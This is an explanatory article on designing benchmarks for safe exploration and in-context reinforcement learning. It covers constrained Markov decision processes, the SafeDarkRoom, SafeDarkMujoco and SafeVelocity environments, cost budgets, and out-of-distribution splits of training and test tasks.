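# Designing Benchmarks for Safe Exploration and In-Context Adaptation on Out-of-Distribution Tasks

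## What the benchmarks test

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward, and over many attempts learns to choose actions that earn more reward. Training usually happens before the agent is used, and it changes the agent's parameters, the numbers inside its neural network. Some recent agents can also learn new tasks after training, with their parameters frozen, by using the record of what they have tried so far. A benchmark for safe exploration and in-context adaptation measures whether such an agent can learn an unfamiliar task while keeping the harm it causes along the way under a limit.

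The central examples are five simulated environments that Moeini, Kwon and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*. They are a dark grid (SafeDarkRoom), a continuous arena where a simulated robot must navigate blind (SafeDarkMujoco, with Point and Car versions), and a running task with a speed limit (SafeVelocity, with HalfCheetah and Ant versions).

### A test run on a dark grid

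SafeDarkRoom is the simplest of the five. The agent starts in the center of a 9-by-9 grid that contains one goal and 25 scattered hazards. It observes only its own position, so it can find the goal and hazards only by stepping on them. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 and ends the attempt. Each step onto a hazard incurs a cost of 1 but doesn't end the attempt. An attempt also ends after 30 steps. The agent gets 50 attempts on the same grid, starting from the center each time, and the goal and hazards stay in place.

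Before the first attempt, the evaluator sets a cost budget, between 1 and 10 on this grid, which resets for each attempt. Suppose it is 5. With no record to go by, the agent walks toward one edge and hits a hazard on its third step, leaving 4. It changes direction, hits another hazard, leaving 3, and runs out of time without finding the goal. An agent that learns well will do better on the next attempt, because its record now contains two hazards and a couple of dozen safe steps. Once it has found the goal, it can walk there by a path it knows is safe. The environment doesn't enforce the budget, so an agent that has used all 5 can keep stepping on hazards until time runs out. The evaluator counts the excess afterwards.

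Each attempt is limited to thirty steps. That is enough to reach any square, since even the corners are only eight moves from the center, but too few to search the whole map of 81 squares. The agent therefore has to carry what it learns in one attempt into the next.

A *task* is one environment with a fixed goal, hazards, dynamics (how actions change the state of the world) and cost function, so a grid with a different layout is a different task. An *episode* is one attempt at a task. Its *return* is the sum of its rewards, which is either 0 or 1 on this grid, and its *episode cost* is the sum of its costs. The *cost budget*, written δ, is the total cost the agent may incur in one episode. The agent's *context* is the record of states, actions, rewards and costs that it receives as input. A *test run* consists of K successive episodes on one test task. The agent keeps its context between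 episodes but starts each new test run with an empty one.

### Decision problems with a cost limit

Researchers usually model such tasks as constrained Markov decision processes (CMDPs). Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026), who reuse the five environments in *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, write a CMDP as

$$\mathcal{M} = (\mathcal{S}, \mathcal{A}, r, c, p, p_0, T, \delta).$$

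Here $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of states (on the grid, the squares) and $\mathcal{A}$ the set of actions. The functions $r$ and $c$ give the reward and the cost of taking an action in a state, $p$ gives the probabilities of the next state, $p_0$ those of the starting state, $T$ is the number of steps in an episode, and δ is the budget. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action $a$ in each state $s$. Running it for one episode τ produces rewards $R_1, \dots, R_T$ and costs $C_1, \dots, C_T$, with return $G(\tau) = \sum_t R_t$ and episode cost $G_c(\tau) = \sum_t C_t$. The problem is then

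$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}[G(\tau)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}[G_c(\tau)] \le \delta.$$

The goal is to find the policy with the highest expected return among those whose expected episode cost stays within the budget. A designer could also subtract the cost from the reward and maximize the difference, but then a large enough reward would offset any amount of harm, which a separate limit prevents.

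However, the limit applies to the average cost, so a policy with a cost of 0 in half of its episodes and 10 in the other half satisfies a budget of 5, even though half of its episodes exceed it. *Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability* (Li, Tang and Azizan, 2026) instead uses the probability that an agent avoids unsafe regions indefinitely, calculated from the agent's physical state and its current belief about which task it faces. This measure suits harms that should never happen, whereas a budget suits harms that can be counted and accepted up to a point.

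A policy of the form $\pi(a \mid s)$ has a further weakness on the dark grid, because the right move from a given square depends on the map and the agent's position does not show which map it is on. The agent has to identify the map from the record of where rewards and costs have turned up.

### Learning with fixed parameters

In-context reinforcement learning (ICRL) makes that record an input. Moeini, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, describe agents that solve new tasks by conditioning on context such as their own history of actions and observations, without any update to their parameters. The policy becomes

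$$\pi_\theta(a \mid s, H),$$

where θ stands for the parameters and $H$ for the context: all earlier episodes of the test run, plus the current one up to the present step.

A policy can improve while θ stays fixed because one of the network's two inputs, the history, grows with every step. If an agent is on the same square twice, first with an empty history and then with a history in which it lost a point by moving right from there, the network can return different action probabilities. *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation* (Laskin, Wang and colleagues, 2022) therefore treats a policy that depends on a long enough history as a learning algorithm in its own right. When such a policy learns, its performance rises as information about the task accumulates in the context. The survey's term for this is in-context improvement.

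What happens inside the network is less certain. The common hypothesis is that a single forward pass runs something like a reinforcement learning algorithm on the context. A more modest explanation, which the survey offers for the weak generalization of early agents, is task identification, in which the network matches the new task to the training task it most resembles and behaves as if it were in that one. Both processes would produce similar behavior on a familiar kind of map.

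The ability to learn in this way comes from pretraining on many tasks, and there are two main ways to do it. One is to imitate how another algorithm learns. Laskin and colleagues ran a reinforcement learning algorithm from scratch on each of many tasks and saved its whole learning history. They then trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict each action in these histories from what came before it, by minimizing $-\log \pi_\theta(A \mid S, H)$ for the action $A$ that the algorithm took in state $S$ after history $H$. Since behavior in the data improves over time, the network can predict the later actions well only if it can infer from the history what a somewhat better action would be. The data therefore have to show progress, and the context has to span several episodes. When Laskin and colleagues trained the same kind of model on expert behavior alone,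 it did poorly on a test of finding which of ten levers gave the most reward.

The other way is direct reinforcement learning over many tasks, which Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) proposed in *RL²*. They drew a task at random, let a recurrent network (one with an internal memory) act in it for a set number of episodes, and used a standard algorithm to raise the total return over those episodes. The network kept its memory between episodes and lost it when a new task began. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the result as slow learning in the weights, which change only once every K episodes, and fast adaptation in the network's activations. Training on the total return makes exploration worthwhile. In one of Duan and colleagues' experiments, a maze with a hidden target, the best strategy was to search efficiently in the first episode and use what the search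 had found in later ones.

Neither method originally included costs. A safe agent's context has to record costs alongside rewards, and the agent also needs to know the *cost-to-go* (CTG), the budget left in the episode. The CTG equals δ at the start of each episode and falls with every cost, so after two hazards on a budget of 5 it is 3. The user can then make the same frozen network act boldly or cautiously by choosing δ. Agents trained by imitation often also receive a *return-to-go* (RTG), a target for the reward they should still collect in the episode.

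Both inputs change meaning slightly between training and testing. When a developer labels finished training episodes, the labels can be sums of the rewards and costs that followed. Nobody knows these sums during a test, so the user supplies targets instead. These targets may be impossible to meet together, such as a high return at zero cost on a map where every route to the goal crosses a hazard. Moeini and colleagues gave their agent only the CTG, which avoids having to judge whether a pair of targets is feasible. Kwon and colleagues kept both inputs but labeled their training data with the remaining budget instead of the future cost, so that at least this input means the same thing in training and testing.

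### Mistakes made during use

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an early catalogue of research problems, gives the classic account of safe exploration. A learning agent sometimes has to take actions it does not understand well in order to learn their consequences. In a video game, a bad choice loses some points, but elsewhere it may destroy the agent or leave it in a state it cannot escape. Common exploration methods pick actions at random or treat untried ones as promising, so they have no mechanism for avoiding such outcomes.

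*Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety* (2019) points out that an agent may cause a catastrophe while it is learning, even if its objective penalizes every unacceptable side effect and it would avoid them all once properly trained. The safety of the learning process is therefore separate from the safety of the final policy.

Ordinary agents can make their mistakes in a simulator, where nobody gets hurt. *Absolutist AI* (2023) gives the example of a self-driving car that learns in a simulation not to hit pedestrians, but warns that some risk of extremely harmful actions remains however good the simulation is. In *Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety*, Ni and Kamgarpour (2026) formalize this separation by letting the agent violate constraints while training in a simulator but not during testing in the real world. After training, engineers can examine the policy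 and release it only if it behaves safely.

An ICRL agent only partly fits this scheme. Pretraining in a simulator can teach it how to learn, but the locations of these 25 hazards are specific to the new task, and on the dark grid the agent discovers them by stepping on them. It therefore makes its mistakes during use. Engineers also have no separate final policy to examine, because the same parameters produce the behavior in episode 1 and episode 50, with different contexts. Moeini and colleagues conclude that the constraints have to hold throughout adaptation as well as at its end. Meeting the constraints in training is weak evidence that an agent will meet them on a new task. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Moeini and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work on diabetes control in which agents trained under safety constraints violated them on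 new simulated patients.

An agent that finds hazards by stepping on them may not count as safe. Under Ni and Kamgarpour's strict definition, an algorithm explores safely if every policy it runs during testing satisfies the constraint. They can require this because they assume that at least one policy is safe, with a margin to spare, on every task in the family. Their agent learns such a policy in training, starts from it, and gradually moves toward better ones. On a dark grid with a budget of zero, the only policy sure to comply on every map is to stand still, so the agent would explore nothing.

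With a positive budget, an agent can explore without ever exceeding it. Assume that moves always succeed and that the starting square is harmless. An agent with a budget of 5 can stay within it on any map by entering at most five unknown squares per episode and otherwise walking only on squares it has already found to be clean. In 50 episodes it can chart a good part of the 80 remaining squares, although hazards that wall off a region would hold it up. Safe exploration in this sense requires the agent to limit the risks it takes in each episode and to remember what it learned in earlier ones. Without that memory, every square is unknown again in each episode, and an agent following this rule never gets more than five steps from the center.

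### The objective for a whole test run

Moeini and colleagues put these requirements into one expression. Let $\tau_1, \dots, \tau_K$ be the episodes of a test run on a task that was not available during pretraining. The objective is

$$\max_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\!\left[\sum_{k=1}^{K} G(\tau_k)\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}[G_c(\tau_k)] \le \delta \ \text{ for every } k.$$

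The return is summed over all K episodes, as in RL², so an agent may give up reward in an early episode to earn more in later ones. It may not trade cost between episodes in this way, because Moeini and colleagues limit the cost of each episode separately, including the first. Kwon and colleagues, in the paper on shielding, constrain only the average cost over the K episodes. With 50 episodes and a budget of 5, a cost of 30 in the first episode and 4 in each of the others would average 4.52, which satisfies the constraint on the average but violates the per-episode limit.

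A per-episode budget of 5 still permits a total cost of 250 over a test run of 50 episodes. Moeini and colleagues expect the episode cost to fall as the agent gains experience, but the formula does not require this. An agent that used its full budget in every episode, on hazards it had already learned about, would satisfy the constraint.

Because the test task is off limits during pretraining, developers optimize this expression's counterpart on the training tasks. Moeini and colleagues prove, under certain regularity assumptions, that any policy their training method converges to solves the constrained problem. They do not prove that the method converges. A policy that stays within budget on the training tasks may also exceed it on others, so how far the behavior carries over has to be measured.

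### Four things a benchmark has to supply

Such a measurement requires *hidden hazards*. If the agent could sense the hazards, it could learn to avoid them during training and would have no dangers left to discover. Laskin and colleagues had already set a similar condition for goals. They chose environments where the observation does not reveal the task and the agent can succeed only through trial and error. Moeini and colleagues extended this condition to hazards and removed the range sensors that would have let the robots in the arena detect obstacles from a distance.

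It also needs *unfamiliar tasks*, because an agent that trained on the same map can recall the hazards instead of discovering them. A new map may not be enough if it closely resembles the old ones, so on the dark grid, goals and hazards lie mostly near the center in training and mostly near the edge in the test.

A benchmark needs several explicit cost budgets. Low cost alone proves little, since an agent that never moves has the lowest cost. Testing with a single budget is not much better, because an agent with a fixed level of caution may happen to fit it. Moeini and colleagues tested each environment with 100 different budgets, which shows whether an agent takes more risk when its budget is larger.

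Lastly, an agent can show improvement only over *repeated attempts* at the same task, with the record of its earlier attempts intact. Moeini and colleagues allowed 50 episodes on the grid and 20 in the other environments. Grid episodes last at most 30 steps, so 50 of them take at most 1,500 steps. Their own agent's context on the grid was exactly that long, so in its last episode it could still draw on its first.

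## Building environments with hidden goals and hazards

Researchers had been building environments for safe reinforcement learning for about eight years when Moeini and colleagues first posted their benchmarks in 2025. The best-known suites either penalized harm or hid the goal, but none did both over repeated attempts at an unfamiliar task. Moeini and colleagues made their five environments by modifying older ones.

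### Earlier suites

AI Safety Gridworlds (Leike, Martic et al., 2017) is a set of small two-dimensional grids, each built around one safety problem. A few hand-made grids can expose a particular kind of bad behavior, but in-context learning requires a large family of related tasks, so that developers can train an agent on some and test it on others.

Safety Gym (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) moved the field to simulated robots that drive to goals past hazards. Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, call it the first standard set of environments for safe reinforcement learning. Safety-Gymnasium (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) extended it with more robots and tasks, including running tasks where each robot has a default speed limit that an agent can learn during training. In the navigation tasks of both suites, the robots carry a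 simulated lidar, a range sensor that detects a hazard before the robot reaches it.

By contrast, DarkRoom, the grid on which Laskin and colleagues tested algorithm distillation, hides its goal but has no costs, so it doesn't penalize reckless search.

The newest suite, *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, June 2026), aims to speed up simulation so that researchers can test more agents and settings. It runs on graphics processors, and its peak speed was 25 to 180 times higher than Safety-Gymnasium's on three tasks that the suites share. The full evaluation took two weeks on a single processor, and Tomilin and colleagues estimate that it would take close to a year on Safety-Gymnasium.

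CRAX has eight tasks and eight robot bodies, and its costs come from five kinds of constraint. The last column of the table is a suggestion for in-context versions, not a feature of CRAX.

| Constraint | When the robot pays a cost in CRAX | What a designer could hide |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | It hits a solid obstacle (fixed cost) or enters a hazard region (cost grows with depth) | Where the hazards are |
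| Velocity | It exceeds a speed limit (fixed cost) | The limit |
| Height | It rises above a threshold (cost grows with height) | The height of the ceiling |
| Contact | A restricted limb touches the ground (fixed cost) | Which limb |
| Boundary | It leaves the permitted region (fixed cost) | Where the border runs |

The Safe ICRL benchmarks use only hazard and velocity constraints. The other three would add variety, but a designer should also consider the form of the cost. Graded costs make exploration easier than fixed costs because an agent can learn more from one mistake. A robot that receives a fixed cost for speeding learns only that the limit is below its current speed. If a robot's cost is instead proportional to its height above an invisible ceiling, and it has learned that proportion in training, it can work out where the ceiling is from a single cost.

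Standard CRAX does not test in-context adaptation. The robots have lidar and a compass by default. In the Goal task, the goal moves to a new random place each time the robot reaches it, so remembering its old location doesn't help. An in-context benchmark built on CRAX would have to remove these sensors, keep the goal in place for a whole test run, and vary the hidden quantity from task to task.

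### Adding hazards to a dark grid

Moeini and colleagues changed older environments in these ways. For SafeDarkRoom, they added 25 hazards to DarkRoom, which made about three in ten squares dangerous. With only two or three hazards, most routes would be safe and an agent could ignore them without much harm. Few maps would have a safe route to the goal if there were sixty.

The agent needs to observe its own position because it can learn from a cost only if it can connect that cost with a place. Any further sensing would weaken the test. If a trained agent could see even the neighboring squares, its costs could be low from the first episode and have little room to fall, so an evaluator couldn't tell whether the agent can learn about danger from experience. A visible goal would similarly remove the need to search for reward.

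In the DarkRoom Hard variant, the episode ends when the agent reaches the goal, so the average return is the share of successful episodes. If the episode continued, the agent might collect more reward by waiting on the goal, and the return would also depend on how quickly it got there. Hazards must not end the episode. If they did, no episode could have a total cost above 1, and budgets above 1 would never constrain the agent.

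### The price of information

An agent that can't see hazards has to pay to find them. A simple calculation gives an idea of how much. Suppose the goal is in a corner and the 25 hazards are spread uniformly at random over the 79 squares that are neither the start nor the goal. The direct walk from the center takes eight moves. The last one lands on the goal, and the other seven land on squares about which the agent knows nothing. The expected number of hazards on the way is

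$$7 \times \frac{25}{79} \approx 2.2,$$

and the probability that all seven squares are clean is

$$\frac{54}{79} \times \frac{53}{78} \times \cdots \times \frac{48}{73} \approx 0.06.$$

So even an agent that knew which corner to walk to would hit at least one hazard on 94 percent of maps. It would exceed a budget of 1 on about 72 percent of maps and a budget of 5 on fewer than 1 percent.

In practice the agent doesn't know where the goal is, so it steps on more hazards while searching than it would walking to a known goal. Suppose the goal is also equally likely to be on any square except the starting one. Among the 25 hazards and the goal, the goal is then equally likely to be the first square the agent reaches, the last, or any in between, so the agent steps on an average of 12.5 hazards before finding it. Under these assumptions no search order can lower this average, and the actual number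 of steps onto hazards may be higher if the agent has to cross a known hazard again.

The agent can spread these hazard hits over several episodes without exceeding its budget, if it stays on squares it knows are clean once the budget is used up. An average search takes three episodes with a budget of 5 and about thirteen with a budget of 1. The worst search, which hits all 25 hazards first, takes 25 episodes with a budget of 1, which is half the test run. The limit of 30 steps per episode adds some more episodes, and hazards can also block the way.

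An evaluator therefore cannot expect exploration at zero cost on this grid, and should expect violations at budgets just above zero. In the paper on shielding, Kwon and colleagues tested their agent at many budgets on the five benchmarks. The agent violated mostly the budgets near zero, where even a small cost is too much.

The real layouts aren't uniform. In the test tasks, goals and hazards are mostly near the edge, so there are fewer hazards near the agent's start than the calculation assumes, but the agent has to go further and meets more hazards towards the end. An agent trained on layouts with nearby goals has learned to search close to its start, where the test goals rarely are.

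### Robots without range sensors

SafeDarkMujoco poses the same problem in a continuous arena simulated in the physics engine MuJoCo. Moeini and colleagues took the arena from Safety-Gymnasium and removed the lidar. The Point and Car robots still sense their own position, velocity, acceleration and rotation, so an agent can tell where it was when it hit something. As on the grid, the agent is rewarded only for reaching the goal, which ends the episode.

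Continuous space makes each collision harder to interpret. On the grid, one step onto a hazard reveals all of it, while a collision in the arena reveals only one point on an object, not which way the rest of it extends. Kwon and colleagues had to account for this when they wrote a "teacher" for their work on algorithm distillation. The teacher is a program that solves the tasks by explicit rules, and its recorded behavior served as training data. When it plans a route through the arena, it penalizes ground within 25 centimeters of any point where it has incurred a cost, a margin that a trained network has to learn by itself.

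Each action in SafeDarkMujoco lasts for five simulation steps. Moeini and colleagues did this to save computing time, but it also keeps the agent's record short. A test run of 20 episodes of 75 actions each has 1,500 actions, which just fits into the agent's context, as on the grid. If the agent acted at every simulation step, the record would be five times as long, and the agent would lose its early episodes well before the end of the run. However, the robot can't correct its course within those five steps, even if it has just touched a hazard.

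The published specification is inconsistent about episode length. Moeini and colleagues give a default of 250 simulation steps, which would allow 50 actions, but their tables of settings list a limit of 75, as do Kwon and colleagues. Anyone who wants to reproduce the results should check the code, because a limit 50% higher makes a difference in a search for a distant goal.

### A hidden speed limit

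In SafeVelocity, the robot has to discover a speed limit rather than a map. HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, and Ant, a four-legged robot, run forward and incur a cost whenever they exceed the limit. Moeini and colleagues took both tasks from Safety-Gymnasium and changed only the limit, which now differs from task to task, so the robot has to find it by running too fast.

This search needs far fewer observations than the search on the grid, because the agent learns about a whole range of speeds from each one. If the robot receives a cost at 3 meters per second, all higher speeds are forbidden too, and if it runs at 2.5 without a cost, all lower speeds are allowed. On the grid, an agent that steps onto a hazard learns about only that square.

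In HalfCheetah, the teacher that Kwon and colleagues wrote raises the speed by about 0.5 meters per second every 25 steps until it incurs a cost, then returns to the last speed that incurred none. In later episodes, if the budget allows, it runs for 25 steps at the midpoint between the fastest speed that incurred no cost and the slowest speed that did. Each trial halves the gap between these two speeds, so three trials narrow a gap of 0.5 meters per second to about 0.06.

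A running robot also can't stop at once, so it may keep incurring costs while it slows down after exceeding the speed limit. The teacher therefore tries a higher speed only if it has a reserve of at least 1 plus its running estimate of the cost of slowing down. When it estimates the limit, it ignores any cost in the first 10 steps after a change of speed, because the earlier speed may have caused it. On the grid, the agent can always tell which action caused a cost.

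### Two versions of the benchmarks

Kwon and colleagues kept the three families for their work on algorithm distillation but changed several settings. They also used the shorter names DarkRoom, PointGoal, CarGoal, HalfCheetah and Ant. If a cell in the table below has two entries, the first is from Moeini and colleagues and the second is from Kwon and colleagues.

| | SafeDarkRoom | SafeDarkMujoco (Point, Car) | SafeVelocity (HalfCheetah, Ant) |
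|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden from the agent | Goal and hazards | Goal and hazards | Speed limit |
| Source of reward | Reaching the goal | Reaching the goal | Running forward |
| Source of cost | Stepping onto a hazard | Touching a hazard | Exceeding the limit |
| Layout or limit | 9×9 grid, 25 hazards; 13×13 grid, 50 hazards | Continuous arena without lidar | 0.5 to 1.0 times a default; 0.5 to 2.0 times a default |
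| Steps per episode | 30 | 75 | 75; 200 |
| Episodes per test run | 50 | 20 | 20; 10 |
| Cost budgets in tests | 1 to 10; 1 to 15 | 10 to 50 | 0 to 5; 0 to 15 |

The larger grid is harder, although the density of hazards is almost the same. A direct walk from the center to a corner now takes 12 moves and crosses 11 unknown squares. With hazards spread uniformly, the walk hits $11 \times 50/167 \approx 3.3$ of them on average, and it hits none on only about 2 percent of maps. By the same reasoning as before, a full search uncovers an average of 25 hazards before it finds the goal, twice as many as on the small grid. The highest budget is only 50 percent larger, and the agent still has 50 episodes of 30 steps each.

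The return also appears to mean something different on the larger grid. In one experiment Kwon and colleagues measured an average return of 1.087 over the last three episodes, which is impossible if a single reward of 1 ends each episode. Their teacher stays on the goal after reaching it, and its recorded data contain exactly 30 steps per episode. Apparently the episode continues after the agent reaches the goal. If so, a return of 0.9 would not mean that nine in ten episodes succeeded, because a few episodes with several rewards could produce the same average. For both reasons, readers shouldn't compare scores on the small grid with scores on the large one.

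### Conflict between reward and cost

An environment tests safety only if the agent could gain something by being unsafe. If the most rewarding behavior is harmless, an agent that ignores hazards will look as safe as a careful one.

Designers can create such a conflict directly. Eckel and colleagues did so in Circle2D, a small environment in which the reward rises towards the center of a circle. Most of the circle, including the point with the highest reward, is a cost region, so a safe agent has to find the best point outside it. In the simplest level the agent can't enter the region. In the other levels it can, and Eckel and colleagues consider these harder because an agent may pursue the reward and overlook the cost.

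Running an agent that ignores costs is a good way to check whether reward and safety conflict. Tomilin and colleagues did this in CRAX with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. PPO stayed within the cost limit in two of the eight tasks at the lowest difficulty, in one at the middle level, and in none at the highest. In the tasks where PPO stayed within the limit, the limit did not separate agents that consider costs from agents that ignore them. The check also shows how much reward an agent gives up for safety. In the illustrated episodes of the Goal task, PPO drove straight through hazards and reached 33 goals, while an algorithm that respects costs went around most hazards and reached 31.

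CRAX sets each speed limit relative to the speed that an unconstrained robot of the same type reaches, so that the limit conflicts with the task. A limit above that speed would never bind, so it couldn't test whether an agent shows restraint. The later version of SafeVelocity needs a similar check because its wider range includes limits up to twice the default.

Reward and safety conflict in two different ways in the Safe ICRL benchmarks. In SafeVelocity the conflict is permanent, because a faster robot always earns more reward, and even an agent that knows the speed limit exactly can gain by using its budget to speed a little. On the dark grid, a larger budget lets the agent search faster, but most of the conflict disappears once it knows the map. It can then follow a hazard-free path to the goal, if one exists, and a larger budget no longer helps. If an agent's total return on the grid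 increases with its budget, this is mainly because it finds the goal earlier, whereas in SafeVelocity it may also be because the agent keeps breaking the speed limit after learning what it is.

### Solvable tasks

An evaluator can learn little from a low return if the task was impossible within the budget. On the small grid, for example, a goal in a corner has only two neighboring squares. If hazards are placed uniformly at random, both squares are hazards on about 10 percent of maps ($25/79 \times 24/78$), and the agent has to enter at least one hazard every time it reaches the goal. This is more likely in layouts with most hazards near the edge. A budget of 1 may still be enough, but if the hazards around the goal are two squares deep, the best agent that stays within this budget has a return of zero.

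A designer who knows the map can use a standard shortest-path algorithm to find the route to the goal that uses the least of the budget, and leave out maps where even that route exceeds the budget. This check is necessary but not sufficient, because there may be a route within budget that no agent could find in the time available without seeing the map.

The teacher provides a better check, since it doesn't see the goal, the hazards or the speed limit and acts only on information that the trained agent also receives. The stronger version of the teacher located the goal or the limit in 87 to 98 percent of its histories in PointGoal, HalfCheetah and Ant, and it exceeded the budget in 5 to 13 percent of episodes across all five environments. An agent with fixed rules and no view of the map can thus solve most of these tasks while staying within the budget in most episodes. However, Kwon and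 colleagues ran the teacher only on the training tasks. The test goals in the grid and the arena are further from the start, so these results don't show how well a good explorer could do there. Running the teacher on the test tasks would give a reference score for judging trained agents.

### No reward for doing nothing

On the dark grid, an agent that stands still has a return of 0, so its low cost can't be mistaken for success. This safeguard depends on the reward function. Many running tasks give a small bonus for every step the robot stays upright, so an agent could get a respectable return at no cost without looking for the speed limit. Moeini and colleagues changed only the speed limit in SafeVelocity, so anyone who reuses these tasks should first measure the return of a motionless robot.

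Results so far show that cost alone can be misleading. Kwon and colleagues tested a constrained decision transformer, a network trained by imitation that receives targets for reward and cost. On the large grid it exceeded its budget in 10.8 percent of episodes, less often than the two other methods in the comparison, but it almost never found the goal and its final return was 0.010. It wasn't idle, since it incurred an average cost of 2.14 per episode. An older agent trained by algorithm distillation had the best possible safety score in HalfCheetah, where it never incurred any cost, but its return was negative in every episode.

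### What the design simplifies

The *sparse reward* keeps the task simple to describe, but it hides part of what the agent learns. An agent that has mapped half of the hazards but not yet found the goal has the same return as one that has learned nothing. Evaluators can see this progress only in the costs or in the agent's path. A sparse reward also makes weak agents hard to compare. In PointGoal, every method that Kwon and colleagues tested reached the goal in fewer than 35 percent of the final episodes, and they conclude that the small differences between their two main methods on this task provide little evidence either way. In many practical tasks, an agent would get some sign that it is getting closer to the goal, which would shorten the search and lower its cost.

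The *fixed start* helps the agent in two ways. Every episode begins on ground it already knows, so it can extend its safe area outward from one point. If moves always succeed, it also doesn't need a map, because once it has found a safe route it can repeat the same moves in every later episode. An agent that has only learned to repeat successful sequences would do well on this benchmark but fail if it started from another square. A designer could test for this by moving the start in some later episodes, preferably to a square the agent has already visited safely, so that it has the information it needs.

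*Resets* remove lasting harm. The robot begins each episode back at the start, undamaged and with a full budget, whatever happened in the previous one. An early mistake therefore can't prevent later learning, and ten collisions in ten episodes are no worse than the sum of their costs. Real mistakes can be permanent, and CRAX takes a small step towards reflecting this by imposing a terminal cost when a robot falls in its Pathway task. In an in-context benchmark, a designer could go further and let damage carry over between episodes, for instance by making a robot slower for the rest of the test run after a hard collision. This would give the agent a reason to be most careful at the beginning, when it knows least.

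The *cost signal* may be the largest simplification. After every step, the agent receives a number measuring any harm it has done. This number is always correct, arrives immediately, and covers every kind of harm in the environment. Outside a simulator, somebody has to build a sensor or write a rule to produce it. Moeini and colleagues acknowledge that their method requires an available cost signal and a suitable budget, which may take expert knowledge to choose, and that risk remains where there are hazards nobody has modeled. An agent that learns from costs has no way to avoid a hazard that never produces one. It would record the hazard's square as safe and might plan later routes across it.

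## Separating training tasks from test tasks

After building the environments, a designer has to decide which tasks to use for training and which to reserve for testing. How much the two sets differ affects what a score means. An agent may do well on similar tasks by relying on what it learned in training, while a low score on very different tasks may only mean that they are harder for any agent.

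### Unseen and out-of-distribution tasks

A task is *unseen* if the agent did not encounter it in training. It is *out-of-distribution* (OOD) if it comes from a different distribution from the training tasks. If a designer generates 400 dark grids by one rule, trains an agent on 300 and tests it on the other 100, the test grids are unseen but not OOD, because the same rule produced all 400.

Moeini and colleagues use a chessboard to explain why unseen tasks can be a weak test. Suppose every training goal lies on a black square and every test goal on a white one. Each white square lies between black ones, so an agent that has learned to reach the black squares can probably combine what it knows to reach the white ones. This is *interpolation*, in which the test tasks lie between training tasks. Moeini and colleagues cite a survey of zero-shot generalization by Kirk and colleagues (2023) for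 this point. Moeini and colleagues object that earlier studies of in-context reinforcement learning, including Laskin and colleagues', scattered both training and test goals over the whole map, so interpolation could explain the agents' success.

In an *extrapolation* split, the test tasks lie beyond the range of the training tasks. For example, every test goal might be further from the start than any training goal. In a *combinatorial* split, the agent has seen each feature of the test tasks during training, but never all of them together. It might train on maps with near goals and distant hazards and on maps with distant goals and near hazards, then face test maps where both are distant.

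Whether a benchmark tests interpolation or extrapolation depends on the training tasks as well as the test tasks, so the benchmark has to fix both sets. For example, if a developer adds maps with distant goals to the training set, a test of extrapolation to distant goals can become a test of interpolation even though the test maps stay the same. When the training data is undisclosed, as it is for most language models, outside evaluators can't tell which kind of test they are running.

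### The placement rule

To force extrapolation, Moeini and colleagues place goals and hazards by one rule in training and by the opposite rule in the test. Let $d(x)$ be the distance of square $x$ from the center of the map, where the agent starts. The probability that the generator picks square $x$ is

$$P_{\text{train}}(x) = \frac{e^{-\alpha d(x)}}{Z_-}, \qquad P_{\text{test}}(x) = \frac{e^{\alpha d(x)}}{Z_+},$$

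where $Z_-$ and $Z_+$ are the sums of the numerators over all squares, which make the probabilities add up to 1. The number α sets the strength of the effect. With α = 0, both rules pick every square equally often. Moeini and colleagues use α = 0.5 on the grid and in the robot arena, so each extra unit of distance multiplies the probability by about 0.61 in training and by about 1.65 in the test.

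The size of the resulting shift can be calculated by applying Moeini and colleagues' formula to every square of the 9-by-9 grid, though they do not report these figures themselves. The average goal is 2.6 squares from the start in training and 4.1 squares in the test. The outermost ring of the map contains 62 percent of test goals, but also 18 percent of training goals. The corners contain 13 percent of test goals and 1.3 percent of training goals.

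An agent therefore meets distant goals in training, but less often. Moeini and colleagues trained their agent on the grid for about a million steps and gave it a new map every 50 episodes. Since 50 episodes take at most 1,500 steps, the agent practiced on at least about 670 maps. Under the training rule, about 120 of these had a goal on the outermost ring and about 9 had one in a corner. The test maps are OOD because the training and test rules differ. However, the goals do not require extrapolation in the strict sense, because every square that can hold a test goal can also hold a training goal.

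### What Proposition 1 proves

Moeini and colleagues support the claim that the shift is large with a mathematical result, their Proposition 1. It uses the *total variation distance* (TV), a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ:

$$\text{TV}(P, Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_x |P(x) - Q(x)|.$$

TV is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no outcome in common. If someone tosses a coin to choose between the two rules, draws one square by the chosen rule and shows it to you, your best guess about which rule they used is right with probability $(1 + \text{TV})/2$.

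According to the proposition, as α grows, TV between the two placement rules tends to 1 and the Kullback–Leibler divergence grows without bound. In training, $e^{-\alpha d(x)}$ shrinks to zero on every square except the center, where $d = 0$ and the value stays at 1, so all the probability collects on the center. In the test, the weights of the squares furthest from the center outgrow all others, so the probability collects on the four corners. The two limiting distributions have no square in common, so the TV between them is 1.

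This is correct, but the benchmark it describes would not be useful. In the limit, every training goal lies on the agent's starting square, so the agent never has to search and doesn't learn how. The test would also have only four possible goals. A generator that never puts the goal on the starting square would only partly solve the first problem, because every training goal would then be one move away.

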